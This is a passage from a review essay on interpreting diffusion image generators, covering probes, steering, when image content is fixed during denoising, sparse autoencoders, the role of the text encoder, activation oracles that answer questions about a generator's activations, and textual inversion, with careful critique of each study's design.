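For gender, 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. The probe's direction therefore has a large effect on the finished picture, which meets the requirement that the model use the content as well as encode it.

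The method also works on newer and larger generators. In FLUX, a transformer, steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering the other way raised the share of men from 39% to 95%. In SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, "a photo of the USA president" usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Steering the 20 layers with the most accurate probes produced Obama in 83% of 100 pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 layers raised this to 91% but damaged the pictures. The result for random layers suggests that this information is spread widely through the network, even if some layers carry it more clearly.

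Zaleska and colleagues argue that the network processes a man differently when the prompt asks for one than when it doesn't. A probe distinguished activations for men produced by the open prompt from those for "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For younger people, the accuracy was 89%. But the two sets of activations came from different prompts, so the probe may have picked up a trace of the wording. The representations also seem to overlap considerably, since steering with probes trained on explicit prompts balanced gender about as well as steering with probes trained on open ones (0.087 and 0.089).

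### When content settles

An unprompted detail could become fixed at any point in the run. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) studied the timing in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, without reading any activations. They started a picture with a plain prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched partway through to "a realistic photo of an old person", and let the run finish. A vision-language model then judged whether the person in the picture was old. They repeated this for every possible switching point, with 100 samples of starting noise, to measure how often the concept still appeared.

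Some pictures would have shown the concept anyway, since landscapes often include mountains. Sammani and colleagues therefore excluded starting noise that produced the concept under the plain prompt. When too little noise was left, they also steered the plain-prompt run away from the concept. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context on five generators, three of them transformers.

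The order was broadly the same in all five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter early. Age and gender could still change around the middle of the run, and accessories such as glasses could change even later. In SDXL, an accessory had an even chance of appearing when the switch came 59% of the way through. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, that point came at 47% for accessories and 31% for physical traits. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which use a newer training method called rectified flow, generally fixed concepts earlier than the other three. But the two kinds of model add noise on different schedules, so their pictures may not be equally noisy halfway through a run.

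In SDXL, how late an object could be added also depended on what was already in the picture. Medical scrubs could be added later to a picture of a hospital than to one of a street, while the reverse was true of a suit. A horse had to be added to a living room earlier than a cat did. A generator therefore doesn't fix "clothing" or "animal" at any single step.

The switching experiment measures how long a new prompt can still change a detail, not when a probe can first read it. A detail may become readable only some steps into the run, and a new prompt may still override it after that. The size of the change probably affects the result too, since glasses cover a small part of a picture, whereas changing summer to winter means repainting most of it.

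Switching from the specific prompt back to the plain one to remove a concept usually stopped working much earlier than switching the other way to add one. Sammani and colleagues attribute this partly to the specific prompt giving the concept a head start. The plain prompt is also a weak instruction to remove anything, since "a photo of a person" still accurately describes an old person. The researchers treat the removal results as less reliable for comparing concepts.

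Results from reading activations partly agree with the switching experiment. Chen and colleagues could read the main object's position within a few denoising steps and could not effectively move it later, and Yamamoto and colleagues could read layout and lighting early. Colour is an exception. It had to enter early in the switching experiment, but Yamamoto and colleagues' reader got much better at extracting it as denoising went on. Both results could be right if the network fixes a colour before the reader can extract it, but the two experiments also used different questions and pictures.

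### Finding features without choosing them first

All of this work starts with a list of properties to test, but sparse autoencoders offer a way to start without one. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the superposition hypothesis as their core assumption. According to this hypothesis, a network represents far more concepts than its activation vector has numbers, because each concept has its own direction and only a few are used at a time.

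A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. *CASL* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a U-Net generator. The activations at each location form a vector $h$ of $C$ numbers. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list $z$ of $K$ feature strengths, most of them zero, then rebuilds the original vector from that list as $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

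The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the features used, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty.

Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector exactly from the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, at strength 5. The total strength is 7 with two features and 5 with one, so training favours the single feature. If that feature is strong wherever a picture contains fur and weak elsewhere, a researcher who looks through examples may conclude that it represents fur, without training a probe for fur.

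Researchers still have to work out what each feature means. Sammani and colleagues criticize the naming procedures as complex and sometimes dependent on labelled data. *CASL*, for instance, learns a linear mapping between the features and a set of human-defined concepts, then edits the features to check the effect. The mapping step is similar to training a probe on features instead of raw activations, and it is again limited to concepts chosen in advance. Features that match none of these concepts are harder to interpret. They might represent content that nobody thought to look for, or they might be by-products of training, because the loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction whether or not the generator uses the resulting directions.

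The main advantage of autoencoders over probes is that they can reveal something unexpected; they don't clearly give better control. Zaleska and colleagues compare their probe steering with DiffLens, which steers using sparse-autoencoder features from the middle of the same model. DiffLens came closer to equal shares for gender (0.046 against 0.087) and age (0.049 against 0.133), but was further off for race (0.401 against 0.266). The DiffLens figures come from its own paper, so small differences may reflect the set-up.

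Autoencoders can also follow content over time. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* uses separate autoencoders for different denoising steps. According to Sammani and colleagues' summary, scene layout forms early and the composition of objects becomes fixed around the middle of the run, which fits the other evidence on timing. They also note that nothing makes the features match between steps. Feature 212 at one step may be unrelated to feature 212 at the next, so researchers have to work out which features correspond before they can say that a concept has grown or faded. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in *TIDE* (2025) by training one autoencoder on the whole run of a diffusion transformer.

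### How much the text encoder supplies

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) argues that most of the meaning in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, its text encoder, and that denoising only turns this meaning into a picture.

Braunstein and colleagues started from an existing dataset in which people rated 1,000 concrete nouns on 229 attributes, from 1 to 5. A bear might score 5 for "is it dangerous?" and 1 for "is it lightweight?". They used each noun as a one-word prompt and generated 50 pictures for it with Stable Diffusion, using 50 denoising steps. They collected activations from CLIP's layers and, at every step, from the denoising U-Net's output and its bottleneck, where the grid is smallest. They then trained linear probes to predict the ratings from each set of activations. Each probe was trained on 800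 nouns and tested on the other 200, and the groups were rotated so that every noun was used in a test.

To check for chance results, the researchers shuffled the human ratings 2,500 times and counted how often the probe's predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones. Of the probes on the final output, 99.74% were significant at the 5% level. With 200 test nouns, if each noun counts once, a correlation of only about 0.12 between predicted and actual ratings would pass this test. The result therefore shows that nearly every attribute could be predicted better than chance from the compressed picture, but the predictions may still have been weak.

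The average error was lowest at CLIP's last layer, and significantly lower there than at any step in either part of the denoising network. Errors at the bottleneck were higher and stayed nearly constant throughout the run. Errors at the output were higher still, and they rose over the early steps before levelling off. Braunstein and colleagues suspect that even the success at the bottleneck comes from CLIP, because CLIP's vectors enter the U-Net before the bottleneck at every step.

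The design largely settles part of this result in advance. The ratings belong to the noun, so "bear" gets the same 5 for danger whether the picture shows a charging grizzly or a sleeping cub. Let $y$ be the rating, $c$ the text encoder's output and $a$ the activations somewhere in the denoising network. The network computes $a$ from $c$ and random noise, and the noise has nothing to do with the rating. It follows that

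$$I(y; a) \le I(y; c)$$

where $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The denoising network could not have contained more information about these ratings than CLIP's output did. It could still have made the information easier for a linear probe to read, and Braunstein and colleagues show that it didn't.

This test could count a probe's prediction as an error even if the probe read the picture perfectly. Suppose people rate "car" as 2 for "is it red?", because most cars aren't, and Stable Diffusion draws a bright red one. A prediction of 5 would match the picture but not the rating. Size causes a similar problem, because a mouse and a house can both fill the frame. Attributes such as "is it bigger than a car?" had lower errors than average at the bottleneck and higher than average at the output, where the representation is closest to a picture.

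Braunstein and colleagues were surprised that "spatial" attributes, such as whether a thing has corners, were harder to predict than attributes such as "do you love it?". They take this as a sign that Stable Diffusion does not learn good representations of spatial relationships. However, their spatial attributes describe kinds of objects, including their usual colour and material, rather than where an object stands in a particular picture or what is behind it. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the probes for depth and position, which used labels taken from each picture.

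The finding is convincing within its range, though Braunstein and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion with CLIP. If someone prompts a generator with "bear" and then finds danger, fur and four legs encoded in its activations, that information most likely came from the text encoder. People should therefore be cautious about the common claim that it shows what the diffusion model itself has learned. The same caution probably applies even more strongly to newer generators whose text encoders are large language models, since those encoders contain more information about bears.

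The finding does not extend to details that differ between pictures with the same prompt. The word "bear" doesn't determine whether the animal faces left, and CLIP's output is the same either way. Such details depend on the starting noise and how the denoising network processes it. Zaleska and colleagues could read and change these details, which is hard to explain if the denoising network has no semantic content of its own. Their steering experiments also show that the middle of the network encodes these attributes in a form that affects the picture.

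An experiment with varied prompts could measure how much of the information in a diffusion model comes from the text and how much is added during generation. In a hypothetical example, a probe on the text encoder might predict the gender of the person in the finished picture 80% of the time, because "nurse" mostly produces women and "farmer" mostly produces men. If a probe on the denoising network were right 95% of the time, the extra 15 points would reflect information that the text did not provide. The experiment would require labels for each generated picture, and Braunstein and colleagues say they plan to build a dataset of pictures with attribute labels.

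### Errors in perspective and shadow

Generated pictures often break the rules of geometry, which they shouldn't if the generator represents the geometry of a scene. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) reports on three classifiers trained to tell generated pictures from real photographs by geometry alone, without colours, textures or any other pixel information. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the line segments, and the third a map of how perspective changes across the picture. Zhan and colleagues, discussing this work, report that geometric errors can distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

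This kind of classifier could tell generated pictures from photographs without detecting anything impossible in the scene. Generated pictures may have fewer objects or more centred subjects, and the classifier could detect that from the outlines alone. The outlines also come from a separate detection model, which may behave differently on generated pictures. Telling these explanations apart would require generated pictures and photographs with matching composition. The study dates from 2023, so its results may not apply to current generators.

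Even if the errors are real, they don't contradict the probing results, because the probes tested something less demanding. In a photograph of a straight corridor, the lines where the walls meet the floor and ceiling all converge on one point. In a generated corridor, the lines on the left wall might converge 40 pixels away from those on the right. No camera could have taken that picture, but the far end is still farther away than the near end, so a probe for relative depth can be perfectly accurate on it. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues' classifier had to match a shadow to its object in a real photograph, which doesn't require knowing where the light comes from, while drawing five shadows that are all consistent with one lamp requires something like that knowledge.

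The evidence supports the claim that Stable Diffusion represents which parts of a scene are nearer, where the main object is and how some surfaces relate to each other, but not the stronger claim that it builds an accurate three-dimensional scene and then draws it from one viewpoint. Chen and colleagues could partly control depth, which also fits the weaker claim.

Probing could help locate the source of the errors. If the activations for a faulty image of a corridor encoded a single consistent viewpoint, the mistake would have arisen later, as the network filled in the lines. If they encoded a different viewpoint for each wall, the network would never have represented one coherent scene. A probe for relative depth can't distinguish these cases, because the order of near and far is the same in both.

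## Can another model put a diffusion model's states into words?

A probe measures one property that a researcher chose in advance, and its output is numerical. Yamamoto and colleagues instead trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about a picture while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is still generating it. The language model, which they call the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, relies only on the generator's activations.

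The method comes from research on language models. In 2024 Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. For example, if a hidden instruction tells one model to talk like a pirate, a second model receives only the activations and learns to identify the first model's tone. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained this second model, the oracle, on about a million examples of several kinds and tested it on unfamiliar tasks. In one test, the target models gave hints about a secret word but had been trained never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals.

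### From activations to tokens

At the picture size used in this study, each layer of the generator holds 1,024 vectors of 1,536 numbers, arranged in a 32 by 32 grid. Llama-3.1-8B, the language model inside the oracle, expects vectors of 4,096 numbers, one per token. An extra 1,024 tokens for every question would also be expensive to process. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore put a small convolutional network between the two models, which works as follows:

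1. Shorten each vector to 768 numbers.
2. Halve the grid twice, from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8, by combining neighbouring cells. This leaves 64 vectors.
3. Expand each of these to 4,096 numbers.
4. Rescale each one to the length of the vector it will replace.

The input to Llama names the layer and the noise level, followed by 64 question marks and then the actual question. The question marks are placeholders. Llama normally represents each of them by the same vector $v$, and the oracle replaces the $i$-th one with

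$$\tilde{v}_i = \lVert v \rVert \, \frac{G(H)_i}{\lVert G(H)_i \rVert}$$

where $H$ stands for the generator's activations and $G$ for the convolutional network. If $v$ has length 2 and the network produces (3, 4), which has length 5, Llama receives (1.2, 1.6). The direction stays the same, and the new length is one that Llama is used to. From there Llama writes its answer in the normal way.

This compression discards a lot, reducing about 1.6 million numbers to 49,152 across 64 vectors before the third step expands them. Each vector corresponds to a region of roughly 64 by 64 pixels, so the colour of a shirt button could easily get lost here even if the generator represents it.

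Yamamoto and colleagues kept Llama's original parameters frozen and trained the convolutional network together with an adapter, a set of extra weights added to Llama's layers. For the first 1,000 training steps they trained only the convolutional network, because Llama might otherwise have learned to ignore the placeholders before they contained anything useful. They trained separate oracles for denoising steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, which took about nine days each on a single GPU. Each oracle works best near the denoising step it was trained on.

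### Where the training answers came from

The training set started with 500,000 prompts and one picture for each. Most of the prompts came from public collections. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote another 77,741, which by design leave out attributes such as hair colour or time of day. Luna also wrote the questions and answers, about five per picture and 2,499,010 in all.

Two of the five questions were about the prompt. For "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell", a question might be what the person is repairing. The other three were about details that the prompt didn't specify but the finished picture showed, such as the dark green color of the letter in the picture for "capital letter a". The generator receives the prompt at every step, so a correct answer about the bicycle shows only that the activations still carry the prompt. Only the questions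 about unspecified details test whether the oracle can read the picture.

To remove questions that were easy to guess, the researchers gave Luna each picture-specific question without the prompt or the picture and asked for its best guess and how confident it was. They discarded a prompt question if Luna guessed correctly with at least medium confidence, but an open-detail question only if Luna's confidence was high, so more of the easily guessed questions about open details probably remained.

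### How often the oracle was right

The test used 1,000 new pictures, 3,000 questions of each kind, and three baselines. The first was the oracle without activations, and the second was the oracle with activations from a different question. The third was a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which received the generator's running estimate of the finished picture, decoded into pixels. This estimate is still blurry at step 6.

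| Correct answers at step 6 | About the prompt | About open details |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle, shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| VLM shown the estimated picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The shuffled control is the best baseline for judging how much the activations contribute, because the oracle still gets the kind of input it was trained on. Compared with this control, the oracle scored 33 points higher with the unshuffled activations on questions about the prompt and 29 points higher on open details. These are large effects, but the oracle still got a third of the open details wrong.

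At steps 13 and 21, the oracle again beat all three baselines on both kinds of question. Its accuracy on questions about the prompt stayed about the same throughout, while its accuracy on open details tended to rise.

The percentages in the table are based on Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments. Luna was the judge in the main evaluation. Because it had also written the training data, it might have favoured answers worded like its own. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the step 6 test with Gemini as the judge, and the two judges agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers.

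A second judge solves only part of the problem, because the judge is told to compare an answer with Luna's reference answer, without the picture. If Luna mistook a cello for a double bass when writing the reference, an oracle that correctly said "cello" would lose the point with either judge. An oracle that had learned Luna's typical mistakes would gain points it didn't deserve. Without a human check, it is unclear how often these scoring errors happen.

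The researchers also sorted the open-detail questions into twelve categories. Between steps 6 and 21, answers about layout, lighting, viewpoint and whether something is present improved little, while answers about texture, clothing and hair, colour and the exact kind of object improved much more. Most of the gain for material and colour came before step 13, and most of the gain for counting objects came after it. The researchers conclude that the generator settles layout and lighting early and details such as texture later.

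That is plausible for layout, where it fits the probing results, but the "presence" scores may have a simpler explanation. Luna's instructions allowed questions about absent things for only 3% of pictures. The answer to a question such as whether a person is wearing glasses is therefore nearly always yes, and an oracle could score well at every step by always saying yes, without reading the diffusion model's states. The categories are also small, averaging 250 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

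Because of the cost, Yamamoto and colleagues trained each oracle only once, with one generator and one language model. Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap over 3,000 questions, but it could explain small differences between steps or categories, since each step has its own oracle. Whether the method works equally well on other generators remains open, though a similar study published by Dahary, Sella and colleagues in October 2026 offers some support. According to Yamamoto and colleagues' summary, Dahary and Sella's team read a different set of activations, the prompt's vectors, which this type of generator updates alongside the picture. These also contained substantial information about the final picture at early steps, though the questions covered only pictures of a single person.

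### Could the oracle be guessing from the prompt?

Activation oracles for language models often give correct answers that don't come from the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a LatentQA reader on facts such as a country's currency. The reader averaged 64%, as did the same language model when given the original text and no activations, so the test couldn't show that the activations had added anything. They then trained a target model on invented people, whose attributes the reader could not have learned in its own training. The reader scored zero on all six attributes.

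*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle recovers nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. The equivalent for an image model would be an oracle that recovers "a wedding in a village church" from the activations and guesses from that phrase that the flowers are white.

Yamamoto and colleagues checked for this with two more baselines. They gave the prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, and both the prompt and the blurry estimate to the VLM. Both models got about 80–90% of the prompt questions right, as expected, since the prompt contains the answers. The oracle beat both on open details at every step.

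This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the oracle was trained on 1.5 million answers about open details and the other two models were trained on none. The oracle could have learned what Stable Diffusion usually draws. If most of its beaches are at sunset, "sunset" is a good guess for any beach prompt, but Llama hasn't had the training that would teach it this. A fairer baseline would be Llama trained on the same questions and answers, with the prompt in place of the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a baseline of this kind for language models.

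The rise in accuracy over the run is harder to explain as guessing. The prompt doesn't change between steps 6 and 21, and the oracle recovers it about equally well at both. If the oracle were answering questions about open details from the prompt alone, its accuracy on them should also have stayed level. By the later steps, at least, it must be using something that develops during denoising.

A more direct test would compare pictures made from the same prompt with different starting noise, as Zaleska and colleagues did, but this study has only one picture per prompt.

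Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the activations contain information that the VLM can't readily recover from the decoded picture. That is true of this VLM, but it had no special training on blurry estimates, and it scored only 6 points higher on open details than the oracle did with shuffled activations. If a VLM trained on the same estimates and questions scored 60%, most of the oracle's 23-point lead would reflect practice with blurry pictures and this style of question. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much more information the activations contain than the estimated picture does.

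The oracle may also infer details from the activations that the generator itself doesn't represent. It has 197 million trainable weights in addition to Llama's eight billion parameters, so its accuracy shows only that the activations predict a detail, not that the generator already represents it. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by using very simple probes.

### Steering the generator through the oracle

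To test whether the oracle relied on accidental patterns in the activations, Yamamoto and colleagues trained the generator to produce activations that lead the oracle to a chosen answer. If it did rely on such patterns, this training should have no predictable effect on the pictures.

For each of eight attributes they wrote three questions, each with a desired and an undesired answer. To get pencil sketches, one question was what medium the image was made in, with "Pencil" as the desired answer and "Photography" as the undesired one. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the average log-likelihoods per token that the oracle gives these answers, the loss for one question is

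$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(\ell^+ - \ell^-)}\right)$$

With $\ell^+ = -2.5$ and $\ell^- = -0.5$, the oracle prefers "Photography" and the loss is 2.13. Swapping the two values lowers the loss to 0.13. The gradient of this loss passes back through the oracle into the generator, where it trains a small adapter. A second loss term discourages changes to the oracle's answers about other things, such as the main subject.

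The researchers compared this with the same procedure using the VLM and its blurry estimate, and with Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains an adapter from pairs of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". Strong steering can succeed by replacing the whole scene, so they compared the methods at equal amounts of change, measured with DreamSim, a model that estimates how different two pictures look to people. The table gives the share of pictures in which Luna, which saw the pictures this time, found the attribute.

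| Maximum average change | VLM | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

Part of the oracle's lead at the tightest limit comes from watercolour, where it scores 0.84, against 0.28 for the VLM and 0.19 for Concept Sliders. Without watercolour, the oracle still averages 0.34, about twice the averages of the VLM (0.15) and Concept Sliders (0.16).

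The comparison with Concept Sliders favored the oracle, because Yamamoto and colleagues tried six steering strengths for it but only four for the sliders. When no strength helped within the limit, they used the unsteered pictures, which gave the sliders a score of zero for pencil sketches. Intermediate strengths might have done better. At the loosest limit, the oracle's lead shrinks to about 14 pictures out of 256. The researchers also chose the strengths for every method on the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for scoring, which helped all the methods.

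The VLM is a better-controlled comparison because it had the same questions, training and steering strengths as the oracle. Steering through the oracle worked much better than steering through the VLM, so the oracle must have learned to connect words like "pencil" to activations that affect the picture.

### Swapping parts of the generator

A second experiment used the oracle to find which parts of the generator matter for an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one thing, such as a red door or a blue one. They divided most of the generator into 1,375 components, mainly the parallel units (heads) of its attention layers and its MLPs, layers that process each location separately. For each component $c$ they calculated

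$$\text{score}_c = (w_c^{a} - w_c^{b}) \cdot \bar{g}_c$$

Here $w_c^{a}$ and $w_c^{b}$ are the component's outputs in the two runs. The gradient $\bar{g}_c$ measures how much the oracle's preference for "red" over "blue" changes with that output, averaged over 32 points between the runs. If the output differs by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.5, so the component appears to push the oracle's answer towards "red".

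These scores are only estimates, so the researchers tested them by rerunning the first picture with the outputs of the highest-scoring components copied from the second run at every step. Luna then judged which value the new picture showed. Incoherent pictures counted as failures.

| Components swapped | Random choice | Chosen with the VLM | Chosen with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.562 |
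| 8 | 0.087 | 0.388 | 0.650 |
| 16 | 0.087 | 0.588 | 0.812 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.600 | 0.863 |

There were 16 pairs for each of five attributes, so 0.863 means 69 successes out of 80. The copied outputs all come from a real run of the generator, so they are less artificial than Chen and colleagues' edits, although no ordinary run would mix copied outputs with its own.

The VLM did as well as the oracle at finding the components for door colour and nearly as well for the main subject. The biggest gap was in rendering style, such as photograph or oil painting, where swapping 32 components succeeded 87.5% of the time with the oracle's choices and 12.5% with the VLM's. Style depends heavily on fine texture, which a blurry estimate hides, so reading activations directly should help most with style.

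Some components, especially the MLP in the generator's first block, scored highly for every attribute. To check whether the oracle's scores were specific to each attribute, Yamamoto and colleagues trained steering adapters on just eight components at a time. Adapters on the eight components that scored highest for the desired attribute produced it in 34% of pictures, compared with 17% for eight components chosen for a different attribute and 8% for eight random ones. The choice of components is therefore partly specific to the attribute, though the choices for different attributes overlap considerably.

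Neither experiment shows that the generator uses a detail that it added itself, such as the green of the letter. In the swaps, the prompts named the attribute, so the components may only have been carrying "red" or "blue" from the text into the picture. Steering imposed a new attribute from outside. Zaleska and colleagues' work on gender and age under open prompts is better evidence that generators use details they add themselves.

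### What the oracle could never report

A correct "dark green" from the oracle at step 6 confirms that words could express what the generator's activations contained, and that the generator only lacked a text output. It doesn't show that everything in the activations can be put into words. The oracle is trained to produce the answer that Luna, a VLM, wrote after looking at the finished picture, so at step 6 it is in effect predicting what Luna will write after step 28. If the generator represents something that Luna never mentions, no training example teaches the oracle to mention it. That content might help the oracle choose between "oil painting" and "watercolour", but the answer would still be one of those phrases.

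The instructions for writing questions narrow this further by ruling out colours between two named colours, emotions that the picture doesn't clearly show, details too small to make out, and subjective judgments. These rules are sensible for a test that needs definite answers, but they exclude most of the content that people find hard to describe, both from the training data and from the test. The score of 66.6% therefore measures success on details that are easy to put into words, and doesn't show how much of the generator's content words could cover.

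The training answers also describe the final image, which may differ from what the generator represented at an earlier step. Suppose the activations at step 6 point towards a dog, but the final image shows a fox. The training answer is "a fox", so the oracle learns to ignore the signs of a dog if it can predict the change. An oracle trained this way is poorly suited to revealing content that was represented during the run but didn't appear in the final image.

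The strongest reason to doubt these limits is that oracles sometimes generalise. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle had never seen activations from a model with a secret word, yet it could sometimes name the word. An oracle for pictures might similarly answer kinds of question that Luna never asked. It might even be more accurate than Luna, if Luna's mistakes were random enough to cancel out over millions of examples. But to name "moon" or "gold", the oracle had to apply a word it already knew in a new setting. Content that has no established description is harder to put into words. Even the easier kind of generalisation is unreliable. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the same work as the paper on safety-relevant tasks, found some signal close to the training tasks but little practical use on the safety-relevant ones.

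It is also hard to tell whether an oracle is reading a model's states or guessing. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often answer with little basis, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. Yamamoto and colleagues removed answers such as "unknown" from their training data, which probably encourages guessing too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked a language-model oracle for the secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. The same procedure could help with pictures, but it would not remove guesses that an oracle makes consistently, such as white flowers for every wedding.

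One way to avoid depending on supplied answers is to train on the activations themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate, so no teacher has to decide beforehand what to mention. The paper studies language models, but the same method applied to an image generator could identify activations that the second model can't rebuild from any description. Those activations might represent content that can't be put into words, although rebuilding would also fail if either model were poor at its task.

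## Do image models hold concepts for which there are no words?

A reader trained on written answers can't settle whether a generator represents something that words could not convey. Researchers have instead looked for inputs or adjustments that make a generator draw things people struggle to describe. Even when this works, the generator may have picked up the concept from the researchers' example pictures rather than already having it.

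### Learning a new word from a few pictures

A text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each token of the prompt. The dictionary holds a fixed set of these vectors, but the encoder can process any other vector in the same way. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, used this to give a generator new words for particular objects, such as one decorated teapot. Their method, textual inversion, works as follows:

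1. Collect three to five pictures of the object in different settings.
2. Add a placeholder word, $S_*$, to the dictionary. Its vector $v$ starts as a copy of the vector for a rough ordinary word, such as "sculpture" or "cat".
3. Add noise to one of the pictures and let the generator predict that noise from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of $S_*$".
4. Adjust $v$ to reduce the error, and repeat for 5,000 steps.

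In symbols, the method looks for

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y_v)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $y_v$ is the prompt with $v$ in the placeholder's position. This is the same loss that trained the generator. The difference is that the parameters of the generator and text encoder now stay frozen, and only $v$ changes. Each object took about two hours.

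Gal and colleagues compared the learned words with written descriptions. They showed people four pictures of an object and asked them to describe it so that an artist could recreate it. For each object, they collected five captions of up to 12 words and five of up to 30, and used them in prompts in place of $S_*$. They generated 64 pictures per object and used CLIP to score their similarity to the originals. They also scored how well the pictures followed prompts that put the object in a new setting, such as on the moon or in an oil painting.

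The captions did worse than the learned word on both measures. Gal and colleagues give these scores only as points on a graph. They also asked people to rank the results of five methods by likeness and by how well the pictures matched the new setting. They collected 600 responses for each, and the rankings agreed with the CLIP scores. The captions usually conveyed an object's most prominent features but lost details such as the teapot's colour pattern.

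This is better evidence than a model's own poor description, because here human writers failed too. However, their descriptions may have been good, and the generator may have been unable to follow them. The writers had an artist in mind, but no artist tried to draw from the captions. Gal and colleagues suspect that long captions made the generator overlook the requested setting. Thirty words is also very short, and a potter could probably reproduce much more of the teapot from a page of notes. The experiment therefore shows that short captions could not convey these objects to a 2022 generator. Gal and colleagues say that the learned words can also miss an object's precise shape.

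### How much a prompt can specify

A simple calculation seems to show that words must always leave something out. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1 accepts at most 77 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408, so a prompt carries at most

$$77 \times \log_2 49{,}408 \approx 77 \times 15.6 \approx 1{,}200 \text{ bits}$$

The true figure is lower, because the prompt's start and end markers take up two positions and most strings of tokens are not sensible English. The latent for one picture has 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 values. Even at one bit per value, specifying it would take nearly 14 full prompts. Most of these latents therefore have no prompt that singles them out, and the starting noise has to supply the remaining information.

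A long enough text could specify any picture. At 16 bits per value, the latent takes up 262,144 bits, which would fit in about 16,800 tokens. Someone could write out all the values and send them to a person with the same decoder, who would get exactly the same picture. A digital picture can therefore be indescribable only within a certain length and vocabulary. One could reasonably object that a list of numbers isn't a description because nobody could imagine the picture from it, but that objection is about what a reader can understand rather than how much information text can carry.

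The calculation is also of little use for concepts, which are much less specific than complete pictures. Giving each of eight billion people a different number takes only 33 bits, and three tokens carry about 47 bits, so a prompt has plenty of room to pick out any face on Earth. But the generator hasn't learned to associate most faces with any string of tokens. "Marilyn Monroe" works because her name and pictures often appeared together in the training data, but your neighbour's name probably won't work.

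People also have experiences they struggle to put into words. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott cites Levinson and Majid, who define ineffability as the difficulty or impossibility of putting certain experiences into words. Trott gives the example of faces, which are very hard to describe except by comparison with someone the listener knows, while common shapes and colours have standard names. English speakers also agree more on words for what they see than for what they smell, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer community, agree equally well on both. Smells can therefore be put into words, even if English has few good words for them.

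Content can also get lost in text when words for it exist. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) alternated between two OpenAI models. DALL-E 3 drew a picture from a description, GPT-4o described the picture, and DALL-E 3 drew a new picture from that description. When they started with a single concept from a list of common ones, the concept had disappeared or turned into something else after five rounds in 26.4% of cases. Losing a concept in text is therefore weak evidence that no words can express it.

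### Did the generator already have the concept?

A learned word vector can carry far more information than an ordinary word. In Stable Diffusion v1, each word vector has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. That is about ten times the most an entire prompt can carry. Gal and colleagues used a different text encoder, but their optimisation may still have stored the teapot's pattern in the vector, so that the generator only had to draw it.

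Freezing the generator doesn't rule this out. Suppose someone adjusts the input to the decoder from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder until the decoder reproduces a photograph of the teapot. The decoder's parameters never change, and the result may be nearly perfect. But it would be odd to conclude that the decoder already had a concept of that teapot, because a network that can produce almost any image will produce this one if its input is detailed enough.

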